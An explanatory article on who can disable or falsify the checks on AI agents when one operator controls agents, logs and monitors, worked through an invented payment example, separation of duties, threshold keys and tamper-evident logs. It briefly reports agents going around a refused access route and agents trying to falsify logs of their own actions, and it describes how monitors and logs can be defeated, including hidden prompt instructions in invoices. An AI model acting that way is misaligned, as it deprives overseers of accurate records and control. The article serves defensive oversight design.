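# Who monitors the monitors when one operator runs the AI agents, the logs and the checks

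## What one operator controls, and why its checks need checking

An AI agent is a system that takes actions, such as paying an invoice or changing code, with little step-by-step human direction. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, defines an agent by a loop in which a language model plans a step, the surrounding software carries it out, and the result returns to the model as input for the next step. The operator is the company or person that runs the agents and decides how to check them. A checker, which many sources call a monitor, is a model, rule engine or person that judges the agents' actions. The log is the stored record of what the agents and checkers did.

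Often one company owns the agents, the logs and the checks. Figuera points out in *Notarized Agents* (2026) that commercial tools for monitoring agents collect their records inside the agent's own process or elsewhere in the operator's infrastructure, so the party being monitored also writes the record. Anyone with authority over such a system can weaken the checks and then remove the evidence.

In an invented example, a wholesaler runs 40 agents that together take 20,000 actions a day. A person spending one minute on each action would need 333 hours to review one day's actions, so the firm uses three automated checkers, all running on the same base model (the general-purpose language model underneath a more specialised one). Five small servers act as witnesses to the firm's only log. Each confirms that entries have only been added and signs the log's current state. One administrator account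 can change the agents, the checkers, the log and the witnesses.

### One payment, from proposal to countersignature

A supplier sends an invoice for €18,400. An agent reads it, finds the matching purchase order and proposes a transfer. Whoever holds the administrator account can already rewrite the agent's instructions, swap its model, or change the supplier's bank details in the file the agent consults. Changing the bank details can also defeat the checks, although it doesn't look like an attack on them, because checkers who compare the proposal with the same altered file will find that everything matches.

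Each of the three checkers then receives the invoice, the order and the proposed transfer, and returns an approval or an objection. An approval rule turns the three answers into one decision. The administrator can stop a checker, edit its instructions, raise the score at which it objects, or take payments under €20,000 off the list of actions sent to the checkers. The last change is probably the hardest to notice, because every checker keeps running and would still pass any test of its judgement. Real designs are similar. *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gosmar and Dahl, 2026) describes "Sentinels" that inspect the messages between agents, and a single Coordinator that sets their detection rules and thresholds, receives their alerts and decides how to respond. This keeps policy consistent across many agents, but it also means that one edit at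 the Coordinator can reach every Sentinel.

After approval, a payment service sends the transfer to the bank using the firm's credential. The administrator could give that credential to another program, which would then make payments without consulting any checker. The bank keeps its own record of the transfer, which the administrator cannot alter or delete.

Next, the firm's log server records the agent, the invoice, the amount, the three answers and the time, and signs the entry with a key. A key is a secret number that lets its holder produce signatures that others can verify but not imitate. According to *PCM* (2026), a protocol for verifiable messages between agents, anyone who receives the signatures takes the holder of the key to be the log's signer, so someone with a leaked key can forge everything that the key signs. The firm's administrator can copy the key, suspend logging for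 ten minutes, or enter three approvals that never happened.

Other information systems have the same problem. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalogue from NIST, the US standards institute, restricts who may manage audit logs. Privileged users who are themselves under audit may inhibit the auditing or modify its records, according to the guidance reproduced in CSF Tools' *AU-9(4): Access by Subset of Privileged Users*. Another control, listed on STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5* page, covers separation of duties, which means dividing a sensitive task so that nobody can complete and conceal it alone. Under that control, staff who administer access should not also administer audit, but at the firm one account has both jobs.

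The last step is the countersignature. The log server computes a short fingerprint of the whole log and sends it to the five witnesses. Each witness confirms that the entries it signed for earlier are intact, then signs the new state. The firm accepts that state once three of the five have signed. This rule is a threshold, meaning that any *k* of *n* named parties must agree before something happens. The witnesses check whether earlier entries have changed, not whether entries are true, so they sign a false entry that arrives on time like any other. And because the administrator runs all five witness servers, the administrator can copy their keys and meet the threshold alone, with five valid signatures on a rewritten log.

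### Concentrated authority and shared blind spots

The problems so far concern authority over the checks, which is concentrated when one party can switch off or edit every one of them. Checks can also fail without anyone misusing anything if the checkers lack independence, meaning that they share the causes of their errors. Suppose the supplier's invoice carries a note whose wording leads a language model to treat the invoice as already verified. If the agent makes this mistake, three checkers on the same base model may well make it too.

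People tend to run the two together, since "independent" serves as the word for both. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, pull them apart by grading an audit from 0 to 3 on who controls the auditor, on what components the auditor shares with the system under audit, and on who could have altered the evidence. The lowest of these grades is the grade of the audit. They apply the scheme to an agent that matches invoices, and calculate how often different audits would catch and report a fault that the agent itself had missed:

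| Audit arrangement | Hidden instruction in a supplier's note | Operator rewrites the log afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Internal team, agent's own model family, ordinary logs | 5.9% | 0% |
| Outside firm, agent's own model family, witnessed log | 8.9% | 90% |
| Internal team, other vendors' models plus a rule engine, hardware-attested records | 51.6% | 60% |

The outside firm is largely independent of the operator but still misses nine in ten of the hidden instructions. The internal team with the varied checkers has the opposite problem. Its signed records expose every rewritten log, and its figure is 60% only because Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that a team inside the operator's own reporting line passes on six findings in ten. They chose that rate and the strength of the shared blind spot without measurements, so the percentages deserve little weight. It is more believable that changing the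 models mostly affects the middle column and that changing who controls the record affects the right-hand one.

The wholesaler has both problems and could easily fix only one of them. Buying two checkers from other vendors would not reduce the administrator account's power. If the wholesaler instead split the account among four people, none of whom could act alone, its three checkers would still misread the same invoice in the same way.

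Organisationally independent checkers can still share a blind spot. The usual engineering standard for independent verification asks for technical, managerial and financial independence, but *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that two organisations can meet it while licensing the same model. The problem is older than language models. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separately developed versions of a program failed in correlated ways. Using a rule engine doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because models now write much of the code that checks other models' work. According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), when one model family writes both the work and the checker, the checker doesn't look for the case that the work omits.

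### Four cases an arrangement may have to withstand

How much this matters depends on what the operator is guarding against. The mildest case is honest error, such as an agent reading €1,840 as €18,400 or paying the same invoice twice. Nobody is hiding anything and the log is sound, so internal checks are the right tool, though shared blind spots limit what they catch. Adding more checkers doesn't guarantee better detection. Gosmar and Dahl ran rule-based, behavioural and model-based detectors over 1,000 synthetic messages, half of them attacks or fabrications. Flagging a message whenever any detector fired did no better than the stronger of their two models alone. That model also flagged 11% of the harmless messages. At that rate, the wholesaler would have about 2,200 false alarms to clear each day, though real payments may behave quite differently.

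An agent may also act outside its task. The Indian Express describes an OpenAI agent that was assigned to summarise public statistics on medical spending. When it was refused access to the Australian Medicare website by one route, it tried another. Internal checks can catch such behaviour if the agent cannot get at them, but that condition has already failed in practice. After the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face, investigators concluded that about a fifth of the participating agents had tried to falsify the logs of their own actions. An action may also never reach the checker. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for recording what agents do, puts its recorders at points an agent must pass through to act, such as calls to the model and to tools, and numbers the entries so that a missing one leaves a visible gap. Actions on a channel without a recorder are never numbered, so their absence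 leaves no gap.

An intruder who steals an administrator account also controls the checks. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a proposal for tamper-evident logs, states that after an intruder takes over the whole host, a log can protect entries from before the break-in but cannot guarantee that new ones are true. Even the older entries need an anchor outside the intruder's control, such as a copy on another machine. The wholesaler has no such anchor, because its witnesses would sign for the thief as readily as for the staff. If the account couldn't control three of the five witnesses, the thief could no longer get enough signatures to pass off a rewritten history. Internal measures can therefore protect considerably against theft, but only if someone divides the authority beforehand.

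An operator with a reason to conceal has all of the thief's technical powers, and more time. More importantly, the operator receives the alerts about its own conduct, while alerts about a stolen account go to people who want to stop the thief. Dividing the account among several employees means more people must go along with a deception, and some might refuse, but the owner can replace them. Internal checks can make concealment harder, but they cannot give an outsider grounds to believe that it isn't happening. Reid and colleagues don't examine people who break the governance they agreed to, and anyone borrowing their long list of controls should keep in mind that their study excludes this case.

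### Where the regress stops

Adding a second checker to monitor the first only postpones the question of whether the checks can be trusted. At the wholesaler, the second checker would run under the same account and perhaps on the same model, and somebody would then have to check it too. There seem to be three ways to end this chain.

Under mutual checking, the parties inspect one another, so no one is at the top of the chain. Gosmar and Dahl note that a shared conversation lets one poisoned message reach every agent but also lets the agents cross-check each other. Mutual checking requires that the members can fail separately and that no single party controls the whole group. The wholesaler's three checkers meet neither condition.

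Evidence that anyone can verify removes the need to trust whoever checked before. For example, anyone with the invoice, the order and the delivery note can run a short program to compare them. For the record of actions, Figuera proposes that the service on the receiving end sign a receipt. In the payment example, the bank would sign a receipt for the transfer, encrypt it and publish it in a public log with witnesses. An operator could not forge that receipt, even with full control of its own machines. Figuera acknowledges that an action that involves no outside service produces no receipt, that at least one service must be honest, and that services today have no particular reason to take part. Only the agent's owner can read the receipts, and Figuera treats the owner as distinct from the operator and in need of protection from it. At the wholesaler, however, the owner is the operator, so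 an examiner would need either the firm's own key or the bank's cooperation.

Someone also has to examine the evidence and be able to act on it, which is a reason to involve an outside party. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) calls for several independent entities with authority to monitor, investigate and intervene. Outsiders also make mistakes, but the operator cannot edit their findings. The operator may still be paying them, however, and Ghanem and Al-Bander reserve their top grade for an auditor whom a third party appoints and pays, and who has enforceable rights of access. Even with outside checks, their scheme still has to assume that the hardware and the external witness are sound, that the parties don't secretly collude, and that any disclosure of which models are in use is truthful.

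### When the agents belong to several organisations

Reid and colleagues sort deployments by how much governance the agents share. The wholesaler is in the simplest tier, where one organisation has "sole authority over the entire system" and can apply every control by itself. In the next tier, several organisations run agents under shared rules. Open environments, which have no central authority, come after that. When agents from different organisations work together, each organisation's logs and monitoring normally stay within that organisation. Chetan Arora of Monash University told The Indian Express that good tools for monitoring interactions between two organisations' agents don't really exist yet.

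So the single operator can see and rewrite everything. When the chain spans several organisations, nobody can rewrite all of it, though nobody can see all of it either. If the supplier disputes the €18,400, the wholesaler's administrator cannot change the supplier's books or the bank's.

A firm can leave the single-operator tier without deciding to. When the supplier starts using its own agent to send invoices and answer queries about them, the wholesaler's agents are dealing with one that the wholesaler doesn't govern. Renting a model doesn't take a firm out of the tier in Reid and colleagues' scheme, which treats the firm and its AI vendor as jointly deploying one agent. That seems too generous when the question is who can alter the checks, because a vendor that replaces the hosted base model changes all three of the wholesaler's checkers at once without using the administrator account.

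## Finding and dividing the power to switch off the checks

To divide control over its checks, the wholesaler has to identify everyone who could defeat each one. A list of its administrators would leave out the model vendor and whoever pays the vendor's bills.

### Mapping who can defeat each check

For every check, the designer writes down who can:

- stop it
- edit its rules or its prompt (the written instructions that tell a model what to look for)
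- change its alarm level
- delete its output
- pay for it, or decline to
- ignore its alarms

The list of checks should include the log, the witnesses and the approval rule that combines the three checkers' answers. Each entry should name a particular person, account, program or company. "The security team" is too vague, because the designer can't tell from it whether one member could act alone.

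Suppose that the wholesaler's finance director approves all its bills and its operations manager receives all its alerts. The map then looks like this:

| Power | Who holds it | How they might use it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop a check | Administrator account; for the checkers, also the model vendor | Suspend the log server for an "update" |
| Edit its rules or prompt | Administrator account | Tell the checkers to trust any invoice that has a matching order |
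| Change its alarm level | Administrator account | Accept a log state with one witness signature instead of three |
| Delete its output | Administrator account | Remove two objections before the approval rule counts them |
| Pay for it | Finance director | Let the contracts for the model and the servers lapse |
| Ignore its alarms | Operations manager | Close every alert unread |

Besides the administrator, the finance director and the operations manager can each make every check useless. They would find this harder to hide than the administrator would, because an ignored alarm stays in the log and colleagues would notice if the servers shut down. But a firm that split only the administrator account would still depend on one person to read the alerts.

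The map should also include anyone who controls the access of the people already on it. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines hierarchical control as a scheme in which one authorisation controls the record of another, so that the authorisations form a tree. If a help-desk employee can reset the log keeper's password, the help desk sits above the log keeper in that tree and belongs on the map. The designer keeps moving up the tree until nobody higher can grant or restore the power. At many small firms, the top is probably the owner or the account that rents the servers.

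### Counting the minimum coalition

The designer can use the map to calculate the minimum coalition, which is the smallest number of independent parties who, acting together, could disable or falsify every check. For each check, the designer lists every group of parties that could disable or falsify it. A coalition can defeat all the checks if it includes every member of at least one group from each list. Twelve parties can form only 4,096 sets, so a short program can test them all.

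For the wholesaler the answer is one, because the administrator account alone defeats the checkers, the log and the witnesses.

Suppose the firm divides all the powers on the map. A checks manager controls the three checkers, a log keeper runs the log server, and five other employees each run one witness. Every alert goes to three people, and no contract for the model or the servers can lapse unless three managers agree. Leaving the owner aside, a conspiracy would still need only two people, the checks manager and the log keeper. The checks manager can have the checkers approve a fraudulent payment, the log keeper can enter it as a routine one, and the witnesses will sign that entry like any other. The conspirators would need three of the witness keepers as well, making five people in all, only if they wanted to change the record later.

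The designer should therefore count the fewest people who could defeat a check by any method, including methods it wasn't built to resist. Adding more witnesses wouldn't raise that number above two. Having a bookkeeper compare the bank statement with the delivery notes would raise it to three, provided that neither conspirator controls the bookkeeper or those documents.

The number doesn't reflect how hard each person is to recruit, so a contractor on a short contract counts the same as an employee with a legal duty to report fraud. It also counts only deliberate acts, so it excludes accidental errors, such as three checkers with the same base model all misreading an invoice.

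### Powers without a named holder

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) tried the exercise on much larger companies in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*. They studied companies that develop frontier AI (the most capable models) and let agents write and change their internal code. They had no access to any developer's internal arrangements, so they reconstructed a generic developer from the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the reports these companies publish about their models, and the relevant laws. They then applied three methods from systems safety, a branch of engineering that looks for accidents caused by the way parts interact, even when no single part has failed.

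One method, System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), tests whether a plan for controlling a system is complete. For each relationship, the analysts recorded who acts, what they do, what they act on and how they learn the result. Where the documents gave no answer, they wrote "absent" and did not guess. The exercise produced 21 relationships and about 50 gaps or inconsistencies. Four actions had nobody's name beside them:

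- keeping up the policy on which sensitive resources the model may access
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use of the model, and writing the quarterly summaries that a California law requires
- pausing, restricting or rerouting a model when confidence in it drops
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator, within 15 days or, for an imminent threat, 24 hours

The power to pause a model matters most here because it is the developer's equivalent of the wholesaler's power to stop its payment agents. Unless people know who holds this power, they cannot tell whether that person is free to use it.

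Carlucci and colleagues found a related gap in how the documents cover the mechanisms that enforce rules. The documents describe access controls, lists of commands that agents may run, automated tests on security-relevant code, and sandboxes (restricted environments for running programs), but they don't identify who writes the policy each one applies. Code reviewers look at one change at a time, so without a policy owner nobody watches the combined effect of many small exceptions. The wholesaler could have the same problem if it exempted payments under €20,000, then a trusted supplier, then repeat orders. Each exemption might be sensible, but together they could cover most of the money.

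The third gap concerns deployment. The executive-level safety officer may put a model into temporary internal use before its audit is complete, but Carlucci and colleagues found no corresponding role with authority to scale back that deployment. The gap is somewhat narrower than this suggests, because another row of their table has the same officer deciding whether to "authorise or restrict" deployment scope in general. Still, no one is assigned the power to pull back a model that is already running.

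These gaps in published documents don't prove that the developers have the same gaps in practice. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* notes that someone inside a company may be responsible for these jobs without public disclosure. The gaps still matter because outsiders cannot check whether an unnamed person did a job. The analysts also acknowledge that others working from the same documents could draw the relationships differently.

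### When control arrives too late

Naming the person who can stop an agent helps only if the instruction to stop arrives in time. Carlucci and colleagues' second method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), examines how harm could follow if someone failed to give an instruction, gave it wrongly, mistimed it, or ended it too soon or too late. They modelled an engineer, a safety and security team, and a coding agent acting on the company's code. A language model generated possible explanations for each unsafe instruction. After checking, there were about 250 explanations, which a separate instance of the model grouped into roughly 30 patterns.

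Several of these patterns could stop a power on the wholesaler's map from working in practice, so the map should record whether each power works as well as who holds it. A manager can withdraw a permission while the agent keeps using a credential issued earlier. A shutdown command may work only if the agent cooperates. An alert can sit in a queue, or the person who sees it may know the safe course but hesitate because stopping the agent would have bad consequences for them.

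Delay was the clearest problem. Carlucci and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI both describe the monitoring of their internal coding agents as offline, meaning that they review a session after it ends. OpenAI puts the delay at about 30 minutes, by which time a person may already have accepted the agent's change into the company's code. The wholesaler's agents take about 14 actions a minute, averaged over the day, so a half-hour delay would let through about 417 actions. Later review may be fine for a draft email, but a bank transfer needs a check that holds it until someone approves.

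The third method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), examines how ordinary variation in several activities can combine into a failure. The analysts described six activities, including writing code, reviewing it, monitoring agents and setting policy. Setting policy shapes the work of the developers, agents, reviewers and monitors. If it drifts, all four drift in the same direction, so every check can weaken together without anyone abusing a policy account. For example, staff remove monitoring rules that never caught anything, permission exceptions pile up, and reviewers get more code without more time.

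FRAM assumes that people and systems are doing their best under imperfect conditions, so it would miss an agent that was deliberately evading its monitors. The baseline security in the analysis aims to resist outsiders less capable than a state and unsophisticated insiders. It doesn't cover a person with full administrative access who knows how the checks work, which matters for anyone guarding against the operator. The map also needs to include the agents, because the baseline's coding agents can read the code of their own safeguards and are technically capable of trying to change it.

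### Separation of duties

The remedy for concentrated power is older than AI agents. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended it under the name "separation of privilege", in a passage that Shostack + Friends' *Star Wars and Separation of Privilege* (2005) reproduces. A mechanism that needs two keys is more robust than one that needs a single key, an observation they trace to R. Needham in 1973. The second key adds this protection only if different programs, organisations or individuals hold the two keys, so that one accident, deception or breach of trust is not enough to open the mechanism.

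In 1987, Clark and Wilson applied the idea to commercial computer security, which is closer to the wholesaler's problem. In their example of a purchase, one person authorises the order, another records that the goods arrived, a third records the invoice, and a fourth authorises payment. Anyone who could do all four could pay an invented supplier for goods that never existed. They also made it a rule that whoever certifies a procedure as sound should not be able to carry it out. For an AI system, this means the person who approves a checker's prompt should not also submit payments to that checker.

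A small firm may not have four people to spare. It can instead use dynamic separation of duty, which lets an employee propose one payment and approve another, but never do both for the same payment. Nash and Poland, replying to Clark and Wilson, gave a commercial example and argued that computers could enforce it efficiently. They also described a widely used product for protecting financial transactions that separated duties sensibly but didn't meet Clark and Wilson's rules. A designer can therefore reasonably separate duties without adopting all of those rules.

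For agents, five functions need separating:

- **Proposing.** The invoice agent suggests the transfer of €18,400. It can't edit the file of suppliers' bank details.
- **Approving.** The checkers judge the proposal and can't send money.
- **Executing.** The payment service alone has the bank credential, and it refuses any transfer without a valid approval.
- **Recording.** The log server takes entries from all the others, none of which can delete them.
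- **Setting policy.** Someone with no part in the day's payments decides which transfers require approval and what counts as an objection.

Dividing the first four and leaving the last with one account wouldn't achieve much, because whoever sets policy can exempt a payment from approval.

Malomgré and Simoens (2026) propose such a division in *The Alignment Flywheel*. A "Proposer" generates a plan, and a separate "Safety Oracle" returns a safety score and a measure of its own uncertainty. The Oracle cannot permit anything. An enforcement layer applies a written policy to those figures, blocking unsafe plans and holding uncertain ones for review. Other roles look for failures, verify them and prepare corrections, while a governance authority sets the norms. This separation lets the operator correct the Oracle without retraining the agent.

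The map also has to include updates. In Malomgré and Simoens's design, anyone who can get a package of corrections signed can change the thresholds at which enforcement acts. The Oracle's vendor also sets one threshold. Malomgré and Simoens demonstrate that the software runs in two scenarios, and acknowledge that they don't yet have empirical evidence for every intended use.

### LogAct, a built example

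Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues (2026), in *LogAct*, describe a working system from Meta that takes separation further. It divides a single agent into components that coordinate through a shared log:

1. A Driver asks a language model for the next action and writes it to the log as an intention.
2. One or more Voters read the intention and write their votes.
3. A Decider applies a rule to the votes and writes either a commit or an abort.
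4. An Executor reads the commit, carries out the action and writes the result.

The log restricts which kinds of entry each component can write, so the software enforces the division of roles. For example, a Voter can write a vote but an Executor cannot.

The most important boundary is around the Executor, because it runs code that a language model wrote. Balakrishnan and colleagues assume that the Voters will sometimes approve something they shouldn't. Usually the result would be one bad action, which the log would record accurately. An action that altered the Executor itself would be worse, since the Executor could then report its later work falsely. The worst case would be an Executor that could reach the Voters, because it might replace them with ones that approve everything. LogAct therefore runs the Voters and the Decider on separate infrastructure, under identities that the Executor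 can't use. Voters that rely on a language model also have no access by default to the environment where the agent works, because hidden instructions there could mislead them. Seeing less may make their judgments worse.

Balakrishnan and colleagues tested the voting on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants hostile instructions in the material an agent reads. An older model with no defence carried out the planted task in 48.2% of attacks. A Voter with fixed rules cut this to 1.4%, and the attacks that still succeeded involved no action for a Voter to block. The rules also stopped legitimate work, reducing the share of ordinary tasks completed from 81.4% to 49.5%. A second Voter, using a language model that could overrule the first, raised completion to 78.4% and left the attack success rate at 1.4%. The average task then took 12.2 seconds, up from 6.7.

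A language model wrote the fixed rules after examining the older model's runs on the benchmark, so the result is weak evidence about unfamiliar attacks. With two Voters, one favourable vote was enough for approval. That explains the recovery in useful work, but it also means that an attacker who fooled the language-model Voter would not have to get past the rules. Two checkers can therefore give weaker protection than one if either can give approval alone.

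The design argument for isolation is sound, but the experiments don't show how well it holds under attack, because none of them had an Executor try to take over its Voters. The tests also didn't fully separate the components, since the Driver shared a location with the Executor. Balakrishnan and colleagues built another version from scratch that lets those two run apart as well.

LogAct doesn't divide the power to set policy. Privileged administrators can add Voters, change their instructions and choose how many votes an action needs. One setting commits every action without a vote, and the recovery agent ran under that setting in an experiment on recovering from a slow task. In another, the experimenters changed the voting rule twice while an agent was working. Such changes are useful for repairs, but would be equally useful to someone who wanted to remove a check. Policy changes appear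 in the log, so an attentive reader could discover one, but one administrator can still switch off the votes alone.

### Requiring several keys

To raise that number, the firm can require k of n named holders to approve any policy change. The simplest way is to give each holder a separate key and count the signatures, as the wholesaler does with its witnesses.

Another version splits a single key into shares. In a method that Adi Shamir published in 1979, the key is the point at which a curve crosses the vertical axis, and each holder gets a different point on the curve. If three holders must cooperate, the curve is a quadratic. Three points determine a quadratic, but two are compatible with every possible key, so two holders together learn nothing about the key. When the holders combine their shares, whoever controls the computer that rebuilds the key can copy it and act alone from then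 on. Separate signatures avoid this weakness, as do newer schemes in which the holders sign jointly without rebuilding the key.

Suppose the wholesaler names five holders and requires three, and that each holder has a 5% chance of being compromised in a given year, by theft, bribery or carelessness. If these events are independent, the chance that exactly three holders are compromised is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95², or 0.113%, where 10 is the number of ways to choose three holders from five. Adding the chances for four and five gives a total of about 0.12%. With a single holder, the chance would be 5%, more than forty times as high.

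The 0.12% figure depends heavily on the five being compromised independently. If there is also a 1% chance of one event that compromises all five at once, such as a flaw in the device they all use, the total risk becomes 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0012, or about 1.1%. The shared cause accounts for about nine-tenths of that.

Raising the threshold doesn't help much with that. The table adds a further assumption, that each holder has a 10% chance of being unreachable when the firm needs an approval:

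| Approvals required from five holders | Enough holders compromised, independent causes only | Enough holders compromised, with a 1% shared cause | Too few holders reachable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.6% | 23.4% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 3.2% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 1.0% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 1.0% | 41% |

Requiring a fourth approval barely changes the total risk, and it makes the firm about nine times as likely to be unable to gather enough approvals. The firm would do better to give the holders different devices. These percentages are only illustrations, because nobody knows the real chance that a particular employee will be compromised, and absences also tend to coincide, for instance in August.

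Whether the key holders are plausibly independent depends on where the keys are and who can get at them. A hardware device can sign with a key without releasing it, which stops a thief from copying the key. It may not stop a program on the same computer from using the device to sign something, so holders need to see what they are approving on a screen that the administrator doesn't control. Backups need the same care as the keys, because if five sealed copies are kept in one office safe, anyone with the combination has all five votes.

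*A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents on MPI and Batch-Scheduled HPC* (Metere, 2026) applies thresholds to agents that start jobs on supercomputers. A group of coordinators must agree before any part of a job receives a lease, which is a short-term permission to continue. Each machine must also use its own hardware key to prove that its device reports no tampering. When a lease expires, the software pauses that part of the job. If fewer than two coordinators remain, everything stops, so the agents can't keep running unsupervised.

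The design needs 3f + 1 coordinators to tolerate f compromised ones, so four can tolerate one and seven can tolerate two. The system will run with only two coordinators, but with two or three it cannot tolerate any compromised ones. Metere reports that all twelve live attacks on the system, including attacks by colluding coordinators, ended with the work stopped. Metere's company makes the product, so an independent test would carry more weight.

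The threshold also leaves administrators with considerable power. An administrator can use their key to approve new machines and policy changes, and to decide which machines are eligible to become coordinators. The rules for choosing and replacing holders matter as much as k and n, because someone who can appoint enough allies to meet the threshold doesn't need to compromise any existing holder.

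### Separation that exists only on paper

An organisation chart may show five holders when one person effectively has the power to switch off the checks. Suppose that three of the wholesaler's five holders report to the operations manager. They use separate keys, and the software correctly requires three signatures. But the manager can ask all three to approve an "urgent maintenance change" and will quite possibly get their signatures within minutes.

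Dividing the keys among three employees who report to the same manager gives somewhat more protection than giving the manager all three, because any of the employees could refuse or tell someone, and a written request leaves evidence. It seems most useful to calculate the minimum coalition twice. The technical figure is the number of people who have to act, which is three here. The organisational figure treats people who take orders from the same manager as one party, so it falls to one. If the two figures differ widely, the arrangement depends on employees being willing to refuse their boss.

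A shared cloud account can let one person switch off the checks without anyone else's agreement. Many firms rent their servers from a cloud provider under a single root account, which can restore any permission and replace any machine. If the wholesaler gives the checkers, the log, the witnesses and the payment service separate administrators inside one such account, whoever holds the root password can still take over every role. The root user couldn't take keys stored in the holders' own hardware devices, but could replace the program that requires three signatures with one that requires none. Both the technical and the organisational figures are then one, however many roles the firm has created.

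Less obvious connections have the same effect. The five holders might all recover lost passwords through one help desk, receive approval requests through one email server, or rely on one contractor to maintain their laptops. The roles in an agent system can also lose their separation. Malomgré and Simoens allow a person, an agent or a mixture to fill each governance role, so a firm could fill all of them with agents under one account and still match the published diagram.

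The designer can look for these connections by taking the holders two at a time and checking whether any one person, account or device could act for both. Five holders make only ten pairs. The wholesaler would then have to move at least one layer out of the shared account, for instance by running the log with a different provider, under a different person's credentials. It might also choose holders from departments that don't share a manager below the owner. The owner would still have authority over all of them, and only adding a key holder from outside the firm could change that.

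### Where one person should keep control

Dividing authority has real costs, and there is a serious case for leaving some powers with one person.

Speed is the most obvious reason. In one pattern that Carlucci and colleagues describe, a controller correctly sees the need to act, but the organisation's own procedure delays them until acting no longer helps. In another, the instruction passes through an intermediary, who may delay it or fail to carry it out. If the wholesaler took an hour to collect three approvals before stopping a faulty agent system, the system would carry out about 833 more actions in that hour.

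Responsibility is also clearer when one person has it. Carlucci and colleagues describe cases where each controller assumes that somebody else is handling the problem. Five key holders who all receive the same alert may each wait for the others. A single named officer can't claim after a failure to have been waiting for a colleague.

The argument about leaks concerns secrets, such as the exact amount at which a checker objects. In the generic developer that Carlucci and colleagues describe, the operator keeps the gaps in its monitoring secret from the model being monitored. Anyone who knows such a secret can leak it. If each person has a 5% chance of doing so, telling five people instead of one raises the overall risk from 5% to 22.6%, the same figure as in the table's row for one approval. Splitting a key is different because no holder has the whole key.

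These arguments are strongest for the power to stop the agents. An employee on duty should be able to halt the wholesaler's agents immediately, without anyone else's agreement, because a mistaken halt usually does less harm than a fraud in progress. But Carlucci and colleagues note that an abrupt stop can interrupt a task between two of its steps. The bank might, for example, have made a transfer that the wholesaler's log doesn't contain. They also note that false alarms make people slower to obey the next instruction. The employee therefore needs a way to complete or reverse a half-finished payment, and a record of each halt for others to review.

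Speed is a much weaker reason to let one person lower an alarm level, delete log entries or restart the agents with fewer checks. These changes can nearly always wait an hour, and they are the ones a thief or a dishonest manager would want to make. If a faulty checker blocks every payment, the firm can pay urgent bills by hand while three holders consider the repair.

Responsibility can also stay clear when authority is divided, as long as a named person is responsible for each power. The wholesaler could make one person responsible for stopping the agents, another for the checkers' instructions and a third for the log, with a deputy for each. Secrets can stay with the few people who need them, provided those people can't change the rules alone.

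A firm of three people may not realistically be able to divide all the power to switch off the checks. If its main worry is honest error, one competent administrator who responds quickly could well be safer than three who are rarely available. That judgement becomes harder to defend as the amount of money involved grows, or once anyone outside the firm has to rely on its records.

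## Keeping a record the operator cannot secretly rewrite

A supplier or auditor who relies on the wholesaler's log needs a way to tell whether anyone has changed it. Dividing the administrator account makes the log harder to change, but an outsider can't see how the firm divides its passwords. The log can instead be designed so that anyone who kept a small piece of the earlier version can detect a change.

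### From a hash to a signed tree head

A hash function turns data of any length into a short number of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 32 bytes whether the input is one invoice or a year of them. Changing a single character produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. An auditor who kept the hash of last year's log could therefore hash the log again today and see whether the result matches, but would need the entire log even to check one line.

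In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so the latest hash depends on everything earlier. If the administrator changes the second entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the third. Correcting the third changes its hash too, so the administrator has to correct every later entry as well. A computer can do that in seconds or minutes, so the chain protects only readers who already hold a copy of the latest hash. To check an early entry, they also have to work through every later one, and the wholesaler adds about 7.3 million entries a year.

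A Merkle tree makes the check much shorter. Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013), in *Certificate Transparency*, define one for public logs. The software hashes each entry, then hashes those results in pairs, then hashes the pairs in pairs, until a single number remains, called the root. In symbols, where ‖ means "joined to":

- hash of an entry = SHA-256(0 ‖ entry)
- hash of a pair = SHA-256(1 ‖ left hash ‖ right hash)

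The leading 0 or 1 stops anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as an entry.

SHA-256 is hard to compute by hand, so this example uses a simpler hash for a log of four payments. The hash of an entry is the last three digits of 7 × amount + 1. The hash of a pair is the last three digits of 3 × left hash + 7 × right hash + 2.

| Entry | Payment | Hash of entry | Hash of pair | Root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
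| 1 | €310 | 171 | 122 | 164 |
| 2 | €18,400 | 801 | | |
| 3 | €96 | 673 | 828 | |
| 4 | €1,200 | 401 | | |

The first pair, for example, gives 3 × 171 + 7 × 801 + 2 = 6,122, and the last three digits are 122. Combining the results for the two pairs, 122 and 828, gives 3 × 122 + 7 × 828 + 2 = 6,164, so the root is 164.

The log server then signs the root together with the number of entries and the time. This produces a signed tree head, which some designs call a checkpoint. The signed tree head is the "fingerprint of the whole log" that the wholesaler's witnesses countersign.

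### Two short proofs

An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the tree. Suppose the supplier wants to confirm that the log contains its €18,400 payment. The log server sends two numbers, 171 and 828. The supplier hashes €18,400 to get 801, combines it with 171 to get 122, and combines that with 828 to get 164. That result matches the signed root, so the entry is in the log. The supplier never sees the other payments. With a real hash function and a year of the wholesaler's entries, the proof would need at most 23 hashes, or 736 bytes.

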